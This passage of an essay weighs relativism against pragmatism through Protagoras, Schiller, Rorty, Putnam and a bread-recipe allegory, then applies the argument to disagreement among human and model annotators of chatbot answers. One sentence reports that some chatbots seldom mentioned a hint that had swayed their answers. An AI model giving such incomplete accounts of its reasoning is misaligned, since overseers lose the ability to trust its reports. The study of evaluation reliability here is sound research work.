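Sometimes we can also prevent the expert from influencing the judge. If the vintner tells a customer that he will taste cherries, he may taste them because she said so. She could instead write her prediction down and show it to him after he has drunk the wine. This would be harder for a speaker in court, whose skill is influencing the people who judge him.

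### Schiller's defence of Protagoras

F. C. S. Schiller, a British pragmatist whose views were close to James's, thought that Protagoras had been right and that Plato had not understood him. Morrison (1941), in *The Place of Protagoras in Athenian Public Life (460–415 B.C.)*, describes him as having adopted Protagoras as the patron of the Oxford pragmatists. Schiller set out his defence in *From Plato to Protagoras*, an essay in his *Studies in Humanism* (1907), and also wrote a pamphlet about Protagoras's speech, *Plato or Protagoras?*

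Schiller thought the speech contained Protagoras's own ideas, because Plato would hardly have invented a distinction that he did not know how to handle. Schiller admitted that nobody could prove this, since Protagoras's book on truth is lost. Keeling reports that many scholars doubt that the speech's account of wisdom is Protagoras's, because it seems to conflict with the doctrine that man is the measure. Keeling takes no side.

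On Schiller's reading, the doctrine applies both to individuals and to humanity in general. How things appear to a person is a fact that anyone dealing with that person has to take into account, but some judgements are more valuable than others. People select the more useful ones, which survive and form a growing body of objective truth that almost everyone shares. Schiller thought it highly probable that a process of this kind had led people to agree about what they perceive.

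He complained that Protagoras's critics had gone straight from "man is the measure" to "knowledge is impossible" without asking how people measure things. He pointed out that one stimulus can feel hot and cold at once. Scientists used this as a clue and discovered that the skin has separate spots that respond to heat and cold, whereas someone interested only in winning arguments would call it a contradiction.

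Schiller also claimed that Protagoras's speech completely answers Socrates's objections, and that Plato ignores its distinction between better and worse perceptions. If Keeling is right, this is a mistake, because Plato uses the distinction in the argument from predictions, where he asks what experts would have to know about the future to produce better perceptions in other people.

Schiller can accept the conclusion of that argument more easily than Protagoras can. Protagoras calls every belief true for the person who holds it. For Schiller, a belief begins as a claim to truth, and people recognise it as true only if it proves valuable. He regarded this difference as mainly one of terminology, but it matters a lot here. When the wine tastes sweet, Schiller can say that the customer's claim failed, whereas Protagoras has to say that the customer never believed anything false.

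Schiller's account has more trouble with outcomes that change the judge. He observes that in moral and aesthetic matters society establishes an "objective" order by "coercing or cajoling" people who disagree. People may well often come to agree this way, but that gives us no reason to think the surviving judgements are better. If a city exiles everyone who dislikes its new temple, the remaining citizens will soon agree that it is beautiful, even though the exiles have not learned that they were wrong and those who stayed may only have learned to keep quiet.

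### Judgements with and without predictions

Someone who predicts an experience can be wrong by the standards of the person who has it, and someone with a different standpoint may have predicted it better. Relativists can admit this without granting the better forecaster any metaphysical privilege. If a vintner correctly predicts how a wine will taste to a customer, relativists can also say that the forecast was true only relative to the customer's sense of taste. But they cannot follow Protagoras in saying that the vintner's belief was better and no truer, since it was a better forecast because it was correct about what the customer would taste.

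Many judgements make no prediction of this kind. Someone who says her soup tastes too salty is reporting how it tastes now. Someone who says working on a feast day is impious may not expect anything in particular to happen to people who do it. Plato's examples of lawmaking suggest a similar distinction. Citizens who call a law just may be predicting nothing, but if they say it will benefit the city, they can later find out that it did not.

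Other judgements combine a prediction with a view about what matters. A physician who tells a patient to take a drug may expect it to bring down his fever and think this is worth two days of nausea. A thermometer can show whether she was right about the fever, but not whether the relief was worth the nausea. The patient can say afterwards whether he is glad he took the drug, but if it also lifted his mood, he may judge the exchange differently than he would have before taking it.

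## Who decides what counts as success

When a customer expects a dry wine and then tastes a sweet one, he and the vintner agree that his prediction failed. But people comparing whole standpoints can know exactly what followed from living by each and still disagree about which turned out well. Relativists use such disagreements to argue that nobody can prove one standpoint better than another without circular reasoning.

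### The circularity argument

In full, the argument goes like this:

1. To show that one standpoint is better than another, a person has to compare them by some standard.
2. If someone challenges the standard, the person must defend it by another standard or by itself.
3. Nobody can go on citing new standards for ever, so the defence ends with standards that the person simply accepts.
4. Those standards are part of the person's own standpoint, so the proof assumes what it was meant to establish.
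5. It will therefore persuade only people who share the standards.
6. People with other standpoints can defend theirs in the same way, so no such proof gives a standpoint metaphysical privilege.

Someone who argues that modern science is superior to religion will probably say that science is consistent, solves theoretical puzzles and helps people control their surroundings. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this argument may quickly persuade a biblical literalist who values the same things, but it will not persuade one who expects truth to seem paradoxical to humans and who values faith and tradition above successful prediction.

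Michael Williams states a stronger version on the relativist's behalf, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes in its entry on epistemology. Anyone who tests their own framework of standards has to apply that same framework, which will pass if it is coherent. Since anybody can do this, all coherent frameworks are "equally defensible (or indefensible)".

That conclusion goes too far. If every framework can pass its own test, passing is poor evidence that a framework is good, but there may be other evidence. If ten job applicants each write themselves a glowing reference, some may still be better at the job than others. A relativist will ask who would assess their ability, and by what standard.

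Reliabilists try to avoid the circle by saying that a reliable rule of evidence is justified even if nobody can show that it is reliable, just as a child can be justified in trusting her eyes without a theory of vision. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken suggests that this may not help in an argument, because people in many discussions assume that anyone who makes a claim can support it with reasons, and a reliabilist who cannot show that her rule is reliable has none to offer.

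A judge's track record can also be circular evidence of its reliability. Suppose a woman wants to know whether her watch keeps good time. She looks at it 50 times, assumes each time that the time shown is correct, and counts 50 successes. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and no watch could fail the test. The farmer who kept a record of snow forecasts avoided the problem because the forecaster did not decide whether there was snow on the ground. The farmer relied on his own eyes to check, but so did the neighbour with the aching knee.

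Rorty's historical example is the dispute between Galileo and Cardinal Bellarmine. Galileo used his telescope observations to argue that the earth goes round the sun, and Bellarmine rejected the idea because it contradicted Scripture. Rorty thought they disagreed so deeply about what could count as evidence that neither could appeal to neutral ground. But in a 1615 letter to the friar Paolo Foscarini, Bellarmine wrote that if it were truly demonstrated that the earth moves, people would have to say they had misunderstood the passages of Scripture that seem to deny it. He doubted that anyone had such a demonstration. He and Galileo disagreed about how much had been proved, but they shared more standards than Rorty's account suggests.

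Relativism does not follow even when two people share no common ground. Steven Hales imagines a dispute about the soul between someone who relies on academic philosophy and someone who relies on the Catholic catechism. He thinks they can argue until one gives in, compromise, look for an ambiguity, or become sceptics or relativists. He finds relativism the most satisfactory choice. J. Adam Carter objects that a belief can end a quarrel without being true. Two neighbours might stop arguing about a strip of land if both came to believe it belonged to the church, but their agreement would not make the church its owner.

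### The Weet and the Chaph

In *Relativism – An Allegorical Elucidation*, Westacott (1998) explains the relativist's position through two imaginary peoples who bake bread by different recipes. The Weet want bread that tastes good, rises well, stays fresh and can feed a whole community all year. They also want to make it in large quantities with little labour. Their recipe nearly always gives them what they want. The Chaph grind and knead by hand, and their loaves are flat and tough and taste, to the Weet, like charred cardboard. The bread sustains the Chaph in normal times but protects them less well against disease or a failed harvest.

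Chaph visitors who see the Weet bake and taste the bread often change recipes. Others admit that the bread has many good qualities but go on baking as before, because they value the physical effort, the feel of the dough and loaves that are almost entirely one person's work.

Weet philosophers tend to agree that their own recipe is better, but disagree about what this means. Some call it an objective fact, and say that a perfect loaf matches an ideal that exists whatever anyone likes. Others reply that nobody has access to this ideal, so nobody could justify claiming that a loaf matches it. For them, "perfect" is an "empty compliment" that people give to bread made by the recipe when it brings the benefits they expect. These philosophers would still invite the Chaph to taste the bread, tour the bakeries and see how healthy the Weet are, but they think that a visitor can remain unconvinced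 without being unreasonable.

In the allegory, bread stands for beliefs, recipes for rules of evidence, and perfection for truth. The philosophers who doubt the ideal loaf are the relativists, though they sound much like pragmatists. They regard their recipe as instructions that have worked well so far, and accept that they may one day improve it or change their minds about what makes bread good.

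As Westacott admits, the comparison is imperfect because people can use reason to examine reason itself but cannot use a recipe to examine recipes. A second difference is that the Chaph who insist on kneading by hand do not claim that it makes bread more nourishing. They like baking that way and accept a worse loaf. Their counterparts would be people who enjoy a traditional way of forming beliefs and do not mind that the beliefs guide them less well. Such people have different priorities from a scientist, but that does not show that different things are true for them.

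### Ranking the recipes

Relativists are right that people need standards to compare recipes, but people can rank some recipes without agreeing on which standard matters most. Suppose both peoples score the two bread recipes and a third from 0 to 10 for nourishment, keeping quality and handwork. The figures are invented. The last three columns give each recipe's weighted total when handwork counts for 20%, 40% or 60% and the other two qualities split the rest equally.

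| Recipe | Nourishment | Keeping quality | Handwork | Total at 20% | Total at 40% | Total at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weet | 9 | 9 | 2 | 7.6 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Chaph | 4 | 3 | 9 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Third recipe | 8 | 7 | 1 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

The Weet recipe beats the third recipe on every quality, so it comes out ahead however people weight those qualities. Someone who cares only about nourishment and someone who cares only about handwork would both prefer it, even if they disagree about what bread is for.

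The Weet and Chaph recipes are harder to compare because the result depends on the weight given to handwork, *w*. The Weet total is 9 − 7*w* and the Chaph total is 3.5 + 5.5*w*, so the Weet recipe wins only if *w* is below 0.44. How people divide the remaining weight makes little difference. The threshold falls to about 0.42 if they give it all to nourishment and rises to about 0.46 if they give it all to keeping quality. A person who gives handwork a quarter of the weight will prefer Weet bread and one who gives it half will prefer Chaph bread, and the scores don't determine which of them is right.

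The order of the Chaph and third recipes also depends on the weights, and changes when handwork counts for a third of the total. If we rank recipes only where every weighting gives the same order, we can put the Weet recipe above the third but cannot rank the Chaph recipe against either. This partial ranking is based on how the baking turned out, and nobody had to choose a privileged standard.

A relativist can point out that the ranking still assumes everyone counts each quality as good. The Weet like to save labour, so they might count handwork against a recipe, and the third recipe could then beat theirs. The ranking also assumes that the list of qualities is complete. If the third recipe needed half as much firewood, a village short of wood might have good reason to choose it.

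The ranking therefore holds only for people who accept the list. But if the Weet and the Chaph both accept it, neither uses a standard the other rejects, so the comparison avoids the circle that relativists describe. Similarly, Putnam argued that which explanation is correct can depend on people's interests and still be an objective matter once those interests are settled.

Rorty thought of vocabularies, the sets of concepts people use to describe things, as tools. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Rorty* (2001), he thought it made no sense to ask whether a hammer, a saw or a pair of scissors is best without saying what someone wants to do with it. That is true of different kinds of tool, but a carpenter can choose a sharp saw over a blunt one before she decides what to build.

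### How far shared aims and failures can settle a dispute

People with different standpoints share many aims, which pragmatists can use to extend the ranking. The Weet and the Chaph presumably both want their children to survive the winter. If the harvest fails and more Chaph children fall ill, the Chaph can learn something about their bread by a standard they already hold.

Westacott compares Habermas to someone who goes further and argues that anyone who bakes bread is committed to wanting it to have certain qualities. The Chaph would then have to admit that, by their own standards, the Weet recipe is better. Critics can reply that people may bake for other reasons. Westacott's example is a baker who wants to poison whoever eats the bread.

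People who share an aim may also give it different importance. A Chaph elder might accept that Weet bread would save two lives in a bad decade and still refuse to give up kneading, much as people elsewhere accept some deaths to climb mountains. A pragmatist can make sure the elder has the number right, but can't use their shared aim to show that the elder gives it too little weight.

A standpoint can also fail by its own standards. The Azande of central Africa, whom the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard studied in the 1920s, judged many statements by a poison oracle. They gave poison to a chicken, asked a question and took the answer from whether the bird lived or died. If the oracle indicated that a sick man would recover and he died that week, they could see that something had gone wrong, but they could explain the failure, for example as the result of bad poison or witchcraft.

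Evans-Pritchard reported that while he lived among the Azande he ran his household by the oracle, and found this as satisfactory as any other way he knew. For many household decisions, such as which day to set out on a journey, making a choice matters more than which option is chosen, so an oracle could serve him well even if its answers were no better than chance. He could have tested whether the oracle was a source of truth by comparing its predictions about illness with coin tosses.

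People who never make such a comparison may find no fault with the oracle by their own standards. A pragmatist will trust it less than a method that passed a hard test it could have failed. But people who see no value in hard tests will not count the lack of one against the oracle.

People also revise their standards when living by them goes badly, as Dewey argued with his tale of burning down houses to roast pigs. They do this by using some of their standards to examine others. Suppose a school judges its teachers by exam results and finds that they have stopped teaching anything not in the exam. It can change how it judges them without borrowing a standard from outside, because it already wanted the children to be educated.

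But a revision may also change the standards by which people later judge it. Suppose the Chaph give up kneading by hand after two hungry winters. Their grandchildren have plenty to eat, regard kneading as drudgery and see the change as obvious progress. The old people remember a pleasure in kneading that the young have never had. The hungry winters gave the Chaph a good reason to change something, but they do not settle whether the gain was worth the loss.

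### Putnam and Rorty on reform

Putnam and Rorty disagreed about what makes such a change an improvement, though they had much in common. Putnam accepted that people's views of the world always reflect their interests and values, and Rorty accepted that some views are better than others. Levisohn (2004), in *Probing Pragmatism*, focuses on Putnam's thesis that people can reform their norms and standards, including those of warranted assertibility, and that some standards are better than others.

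Rorty could accept those words, since he had written that new standards may be better "in the sense that they come to seem clearly better than their predecessors". But Levisohn asks to whom they will seem better. If the answer is whoever dominates the culture in future, the winners of any struggle can call themselves reformers.

Rorty answered that the new standards must come to seem better to *us*. He included in "us" future people whom we can recognise as better versions of ourselves, because they changed their beliefs through what we would now count as rational persuasion and not force.

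The Chaph could taste Weet bread, visit the storehouses, argue for a year and then change recipes. Or the Weet could buy up all the grain and sell the Chaph only finished loaves. The grandchildren might be equally content either way, but on Rorty's account the Chaph would have carried out a reform only if they had argued and made up their own minds. This requirement partly answers Russell's fear that, if pragmatists were right, warships would ultimately settle questions of truth.

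Levisohn finds the answer unstable because if we can already imagine an argument that would rationally persuade our grandchildren, it should have persuaded us too. But we can trust a process without knowing where it will lead, just as someone may be ready to accept the verdict of a fair trial before hearing the evidence. Rorty only needs to say that our grandchildren may hear arguments and have experiences that we have not.

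Levisohn's other objection is harder to answer. He argues that people who hope for reform want real improvements, not only changes that will seem like improvements to people they respect. Suppose the Chaph changed recipes after an open and honest discussion, a process Rorty would approve of, and they are pleased with the softer bread. But it is slowly ruining their teeth, and everyone blames the toothache on old age.

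Rorty wrote that the only point in contrasting the true with the merely justified is to contrast "a possible future with the actual present". On this view, saying that the Chaph may be wrong about their bread means that someone may later discover the harm and convince them of it. This works for any mistake that somebody could still discover. But if the Chaph die out before anyone examines their teeth, nobody will be left to convince, and Putnam would still want to say that the bread had harmed them. James and Dewey had the same problem with evidence that nobody can recover.

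According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Rorty thought that aiming at truth, as opposed to justification, gives people nothing further to do. A Chaph dentist would examine the same teeth whether she wanted true beliefs about the bread or only well-justified ones. But first she has to suspect that a change everyone liked might have been a mistake. A follower of Rorty can suspect this too, but has to express it as a guess about what people will think later, whereas Putnam can express it as a question about the teeth.

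Putnam sometimes described Rorty ungenerously. In a passage reproduced in *Hilary Putnam on Richard Rorty*, he writes that for Rorty "true" is just an adjective we use to "commend" beliefs we like, which makes Rorty sound like the Weet philosophers who call perfection an empty compliment. This fits Rorty's earlier work better than his later work. In 1982 he still drew on James's definition of truth as what is good in the way of belief, but he later rejected all attempts to explain truth in terms of other concepts, and he did not reduce it to justification. Voparil (2026) also reads him as allowing reasoned judgements of better and worse, based on standards that belong to a practice. On that reading, bakers can criticise a loaf by the standards of baking, whatever most of them think of it.

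### Assessing claims from another perspective

Some philosophers of science have looked for a check that goes beyond one group's present opinion without requiring a view from nowhere. In *Four Kinds of Perspectival Truth*, Massimi (2016) compares several ways truth could depend on perspective and defends the one she thinks comes closest to what realists want.

*Two scientific perspectives on nerve signal propagation* explains her proposal. Scientists make a claim in a "context of use", with standards such as accuracy, testability within set limits and usefulness for further research. A claim can meet these standards and still be true in one perspective and false in another. Scientists with another perspective therefore provide a "context of assessment", where they use further evidence, such as new experiments, to check whether the claim still meets its original standards. If it does, it counts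 as true across perspectives.

Estimates of the earth's age show how this could work. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated, from the rate at which a molten earth would cool, that the planet had been solid for 20 to 40 million years. After the discovery of radioactivity, other scientists dated rocks by the decay of uranium and found some many times older. Their method was new, but it showed that Kelvin's figure was wrong by his own standard, since he had wanted it to be accurate.

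This avoids one kind of circular reasoning, because the assessors do not reject a claim for failing to meet a standard it was never meant to meet. But they rely on their own evidence, which the other side may not accept. The proposal also does not rank the standards. If one group of scientists wants accuracy and another wants simple models that suggest new experiments, each group's claims may pass every test meant for them. In a review of Massimi's book on her perspectival realism, Potochnik asks whether it does justice to how communities shape scientific knowledge. Communities choose many of the standards, so a check that takes the standards as given may miss part of the communities' influence.

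John MacFarlane, a contemporary relativist, also uses the phrase "context of assessment", but for him the assessor's own standards help determine whether a claim is true. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses his example of a man who says he knows he has two dollars in his pocket because he remembers putting his change there. Someone later objects that the man could not rule out forged notes. On MacFarlane's view, "he knew" can be true as assessed by the man's ordinary standards and false as assessed by the objector's stricter ones.

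MacFarlane offers this as an account of how people use the word "know", not as advice on ranking judges. It would be risky as advice, because we need to distinguish a judge who failed at a task from one who succeeded at a task we would not have set. Massimi's assessors can make that distinction because they ask what the claim was meant to achieve.

Martin Kusch defends relativism more directly. In a 2010 reply to Boghossian, he accepted that by "justified" relativists mean "justified according to the system I accept", but argued that at least one version of this position survives Boghossian's charge of incoherence.

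If Kusch is right, a relativist can rank judges without contradiction. She can say that, according to standards both peoples accept, the Weet recipe is better than the third. But anyone, even someone who rejects the standards, can check that statement by adding up the scores. It therefore looks like a truth about how the recipes compare by those standards, not one that holds only from her standpoint.

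### Where pragmatists and relativists really differ

Much of the disagreement between pragmatists and relativists is about words. Pragmatists and most relativists would choose the Weet recipe over the third, and would try to persuade the Chaph by showing them bread instead of a proof. Rorty thought that no argument could strengthen the case for open-minded discussion without presupposing its norms. He held that people who differ this deeply can persuade each other, if at all, only by comparing in detail the lives that different practices lead to. The tour of the Weet bakeries is such a comparison.

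A pragmatist may call a belief "truer" where a relativist calls it "better by standards we share". If they expect the same experiences and would act the same way, Peirce's method of clarifying ideas gives no reason to think they disagree about the belief.

The pragmatist and the relativist do disagree if the relativist accepts Williams's version of the circularity argument and concludes that all coherent frameworks are equally defensible. She would then have no reason to prefer a framework that had survived many risky predictions to one that had never made any. Most relativists avoid this conclusion because they accept predictive success as a good reason to prefer a standpoint.

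Relativists and pragmatists may also differ about what to do when a ranking leaves a pair unordered. A relativist might say that the Weet and the Chaph have different values and inquire no further. A pragmatist in Dewey's tradition would ask whether handwork gives the Chaph what they want from it. If they enjoy it mainly because they work together, they could knead the dough by machine and shape the loaves as a group. The Weet might also discover that they miss working with their hands. Either people might then give handwork more or less weight. Relativists can carry out the same inquiry. It isn't guaranteed to bring the two peoples closer, but pragmatism gives more reason than relativism to expect that it will.

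Rorty and Putnam's disagreement about mistakes that nobody will ever discover is also real, but it doesn't affect how people rank judges, since such mistakes cannot appear in anyone's record. Mistakes that people could discover but have no reason to look for matter more in practice. The Chaph were content with their bread, so they had no reason to examine their teeth. Somebody therefore needed the job of checking for harm even when nobody had complained.

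## What disagreement among evaluators of AI outputs shows

Companies that build chatbots hire annotators to do a similar job. Annotators read a model's answers and label them, for example as "unsafe" or "better than the other answer", whether or not any user has complained. Developers use the labels to train models to write more of what annotators prefer, and to compare finished models by how often their answers win. Because people are slow and expensive, developers also use models as judges, and usually defend this by reporting how often those models agree with people.

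### How the majority becomes the standard

Training and scoring are simplest when each answer has one correct label, so developers who collect several labels often keep the one that most annotators chose. In *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on annotator disagreement, Xu and Jurgens (2026) point out two problems with this: on complex tasks the people who know most may be in the minority, and some tasks allow more than one valid interpretation.

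Suppose the makers of the health chatbot send its answer about the sore leg to five annotators, a nurse and four people with no medical training. The four find the answer clear and reassuring and label it good, but the nurse labels it unsafe. The makers record "good" as the correct label, which puts a mistake on the nurse's record. If they had hired four nurses and one layperson, the label would probably have gone the other way. Their hiring made the majority's standpoint the standard, though nobody at the company had decided that clarity matters more than urgency.

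That standpoint has no metaphysical privilege, and it has no earned authority either, because nobody checked how well the four laypeople had judged such answers before. A majority can be good evidence when its members judge separately and each is right more often than not. But they also have to be answering the same question, and the nurse was answering a different question from the other four.

Recording percentages instead of a single label does not solve the problem by itself. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask whose preferences define success, and use an invented example to show why this matters. Two groups of equal size choose between options A and B, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second choose A, so half of all people choose A. A model that predicts 20% for the first group and 80% for the second also predicts half overall, so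 it matches the population exactly but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

### Whether data perspectivism is relativist

Data perspectivism is the practice of keeping annotators' differing labels instead of merging them into one correct label. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms. Weak perspectivism considers several perspectives only during annotation. Strong perspectivism also requires the model's output to reflect them. A weak perspectivist would keep all five labels for the answer about the leg and record who gave each. A strong perspectivist might train a model judge to report that most laypeople would call the answer good and most nurses would call it unsafe.

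Perspectivism is usually narrower than cognitive relativism, though the two can sound alike, especially when perspectivists say that the correct label depends on who is judging. Perspectivists usually say this about particular tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive, while a cognitive relativist says it about every statement. Khurana and colleagues want a model to determine first whether an input calls for several perspectives. They also accept that some labels are simply wrong because annotators misread the instructions or stopped paying attention. A perspectivist can therefore keep a nurse's label and a layperson's label as two reasonable verdicts, and throw out the label of a third person who rated a different answer by mistake.

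A realist can also be a perspectivist. She may keep all five labels because she does not yet know which are right, or because "good" does not specify what the answer is good for. Keeping several labels does not commit anyone to a view about what makes a label true.

The practice may lead researchers to treat every stray label as a point of view. Xu and Jurgens cite Valette (2024) for the criticism that detailed labelling schemes may inflate disagreement, because annotators become less consistent when their working conditions are poor. An annotator paid by the item may give an answer three points out of five after six hours of work and give the same answer four the next morning. The difference reflects her working conditions, and if researchers preserve it as a perspective, they credit her with a view she does not hold. They also have less reason to ask whether the company should pay her better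 or let her rest.

Keeping dissenting labels does not guarantee that a model will learn from them. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar et al., 2026) tested how well 15 algorithms predicted individual annotators' ratings across 46 datasets. The algorithms made larger errors for annotators who disagreed with others more often, but the study did not find that they did worse for annotators who had supplied fewer ratings. Dissenters may apply their own standards, which an algorithm trained mostly on other people's ratings fails to learn, or some may have rated carelessly and therefore unpredictably. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it measures dissent by the share of other annotators who gave a different rating.

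### Telling an error from a difference of standard

One way to separate annotators' errors from differences in their standards is to ask the same person again. Xu and Jurgens report that Abercrombie and colleagues found annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks. If an annotator changes her verdict without learning anything new, at least one of the two labels reflects her standard poorly.

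Model judges can do worse. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, showed three of them pairs of answers in both orders and asked which was better. Swapping the order reversed the verdict on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the pairs. These reversals are errors whatever one thinks a good answer is, because nobody would defend a standard on which the better answer is whichever comes first. When Jha asked one judge for its verdict as a single symbol instead of in a structured format, it gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of 500 pairs.

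Repeating an evaluation reveals only errors that vary from one attempt to the next. Someone who believes that a blood clot always hurts in both legs will make the same mistake every time, and so will look very consistent.

Researchers can catch that kind of mistake by supplying the missing facts. Khurana and colleagues call input ambiguous when the reader lacks information needed to interpret it, and polyphonic when it is clear but open to several valid judgements. A comment containing a slur that its targets have reclaimed is ambiguous until we know who wrote it. "I hate boomers" is polyphonic because readers understand it but disagree about whether boomers can be targets of hate speech. New information should reduce disagreement about ambiguous input but may leave disagreement about polyphonic input unchanged.

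The chatbot's makers could tell the four laypeople that swelling in one calf after a flight can mean a clot. If two of them then call the answer unsafe, they have corrected themselves by a standard they already held, much as the gymnastics teacher did when he heard the music. If the other two still call it good, they may be rating how clear it is.

Asking for reasons would help explain why evaluators disagree. A layperson who writes "easy to follow" and a nurse who writes "one-sided swelling" have judged different things, and the makers can ask two separate questions next time. Reasons can also expose a false agreement, as when two people call an answer unsafe but one of them has misread the dose. Stated reasons are weaker evidence when they come from a model judge, because some chatbots seldom mentioned the hint that had swayed their answers. People can also invent a respectable reason after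 the fact.

Researchers can also look for group patterns that hold over many items, since random mistakes should not correlate with the groups annotators belong to. Xu and Jurgens describe a study in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. They also warn that demographic differences do not consistently explain labels on less socially charged tasks, such as judging how similar two words are, and that a group's average does not predict each member's labels.

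Even a stable pattern of disagreement does not fully settle whether one group made errors or the groups applied different standards. The community members may have known what the slang meant when the academics did not, in which case the academics were wrong. Or both groups may have understood it but disagreed about what counts as a threat. A group can also share a mistake if all its members learned from the same outdated manual. The checks therefore work best together. If a disagreement persists after repetition and new information, and each side can give reasons the other understands, it probably reflects a difference of standard.

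### Marking answers about COVID-19

Disagreement can arise even when everyone is supposed to apply one standard. For *Structured Disagreement in Health-Literacy Annotation* (2026), Kellert, Kondury and colleagues collected 6,323 answers to questions about COVID-19 from 299 people in Ecuador and Peru. Four students at Arizona State University scored the answers independently from 0 to 1, usually in steps of 0.25, by how closely each matched official health guidance. Their agreement ranged from moderate to substantial on the seven questions in the main analysis.

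Differences between questions accounted for 34% of the variation in marks and differences between markers for about 1%, leaving 65% unaccounted for. Kellert and colleagues conclude that disagreement comes mainly from the difficulty of the questions, not from the markers. But the calculation divides up variation in marks, not disagreement. If most people in the survey knew how the virus spreads and few knew whether masks can be reused, marks would vary widely between questions even if the four students agreed on every answer.

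The 1% does show that no student was much harsher than the others on average, which is unsurprising because they had trained together on the same marking scheme. We can infer little from it about how a Kichwa-speaking health worker in the Andes would have marked the answers, and the researchers warn that markers from one university may share biases.

A second finding gives more support to perspectivism. Overall, townspeople scored 0.70 and rural people 0.64. The gap was wider on questions where the markers agreed closely. Where agreement was moderate, rural people scored higher, and where it was low, there was no significant difference. The overall averages don't show this variation. However, each level of agreement covers different questions, so the reversal may have more to do with the content of the questions than with how much the markers disagreed.

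Kellert and colleagues argue that strong perspectivism is statistically necessary for tasks like this, meaning that researchers should build disagreement into how they train and evaluate models. But their own analysis needed only the separate marks, which weak perspectivism already preserves.

### Changing who does the labelling

The students applied a written marking scheme, but annotators who compare chatbot answers often have much more freedom, so who they are may matter more. Jha tested this with MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. For each comparison, two ordinary crowdworkers and two experts screened by the dataset's makers said which answer was better.

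The two experts disagreed on half of the comparisons, so a "majority" of two often depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule. Jha avoided this by focusing on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. On 23.6% of these, the experts' label differed from the crowdworkers', and on 9.2% the two pairs named opposite winners. In a second dataset, the makers of a benchmark and experts they had recruited judged the same answers. On 246 items where each side was unanimous, their labels differed 30.5% of the time and they named opposite winners 8.5% of the time.

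In both datasets, all six models kept the same rank whichever group's labels Jha used. This can happen because reversals can cancel out. When experts replace crowdworkers, a model may lose some comparisons but win others, so its total hardly changes.

Jha warns against taking much comfort from this. Changing the annotators typically moved a model's win rate by about two percentage points, which affects the ranking only when another model's win rate is close. Two of the six models were 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly drew new samples from the same comparisons, at least one model changed places in 28% of the samples. Jha estimates that the chance of at least one change would be 86% with ten models spread evenly over the same range, and over 99.9% with twenty. These estimates assume that the shifts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve,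 and only six models were available to check that assumption.

A developer with a long list of models could report a partial ranking that includes only the pairs both groups of annotators put in the same order. This would not help anyone who trains a model on the individual labels, because the reversals do not cancel out in those labels.

Part of what Jha found may be ordinary inconsistency. Each group supplied only two people per comparison, so the data cannot show how often a second pair of experts would have contradicted the first. The experts disagreed with each other often enough that this must happen sometimes. The study also cannot show which group was right. The experts' authority would have to come from their record on this kind of question rather than from their title, and MultiPref does not record what happened when people relied on the answers.

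The three model judges agreed more often with the crowdworkers than with the experts. On pairs where a judge gave the same verdict in both orders, the gaps were 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. On the measure that Jha had chosen in advance, which includes the other pairs, they were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of these were small enough to be chance. Even so, on the first measure, one judge agreed with the crowdworkers 54% of the time and with the experts 47% of the time, so its makers could truthfully report either figure as its agreement with people, depending on whom they had hired.

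### When a model judge takes a person's place

A figure like 54% means little unless we know how often people agree with each other. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, therefore propose a test that asks whether a model judge fits into a group of annotators about as well as another person would. It goes like this:

1. Draw a random sample of items, and for each one take three human labels.
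2. Measure how far these labels agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.
3. Replace one of the three labels on each item with the model's label, and measure agreement again.
4. Repeat this several hundred times with new samples.
5. Pass the model if, in at least 95% of the samples, it has increased disagreement by less than a tenth.

For example, if people's agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the model may lower agreement by up to 0.04. People who label images of cats and dogs will agree much more than people who rate jokes, so the margin is smaller for the image labels.

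Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. With the standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 pairings of model and dataset. One dataset, of small photographs, also had labels that could serve as correct answers, so the researchers could check whether models that agreed with people were also accurate. They compared 45 combinations of model and prompting method on it. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, who was right 94% of the time. Eight of those nine passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. Agreeing with people is therefore a good sign of accuracy when people are nearly always right.

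The result changes when annotators hold different standards. In a simulation, Omar and colleagues created ten annotators in two groups and gave each group its own correct answer for every item. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer slips than the human annotators, whereas a model that followed the larger group could pass even with somewhat more slips than they made.

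The researchers intended this behavior, because they designed the test to check whether a model preserves what annotators have in common. For studies that aim to represent each group, they recommend running the test separately within each one. They did this with a dataset on the safety of chatbot conversations, dividing its 123 annotators into 13 overlapping groups by age, education, gender and race. Four models passed when all the annotators were taken together, but only Google's Gemma-3-12B passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx annotators. The failures were narrow, and running 13 tests on a model gives it 13 chances to fail, so the results are a reason to look more closely at those models but not yet proof of bias.

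The test also becomes unreliable when people hardly agree. A simulated model that labelled items at random never passed when human agreement was between 0.1 and 0.2, but it passed in 6–12% of runs when agreement was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62–92% when it was below 0.05. When people agree so little, their labels as a group are close to random, so a model's random labels resemble them. Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2, and several of their own datasets of people's preferences fall below that level.

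Low agreement does not always mean that annotators are guessing. Suppose five annotators always prefer the shorter answer and five always prefer the longer one. Two annotators picked at random will agree only four times in nine, less often than if they had tossed coins, even though each annotator is perfectly consistent. A researcher could not detect this consistency from the agreement score alone, but could see it by checking which annotator gave which label.

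### Ranking judges by agreement alone

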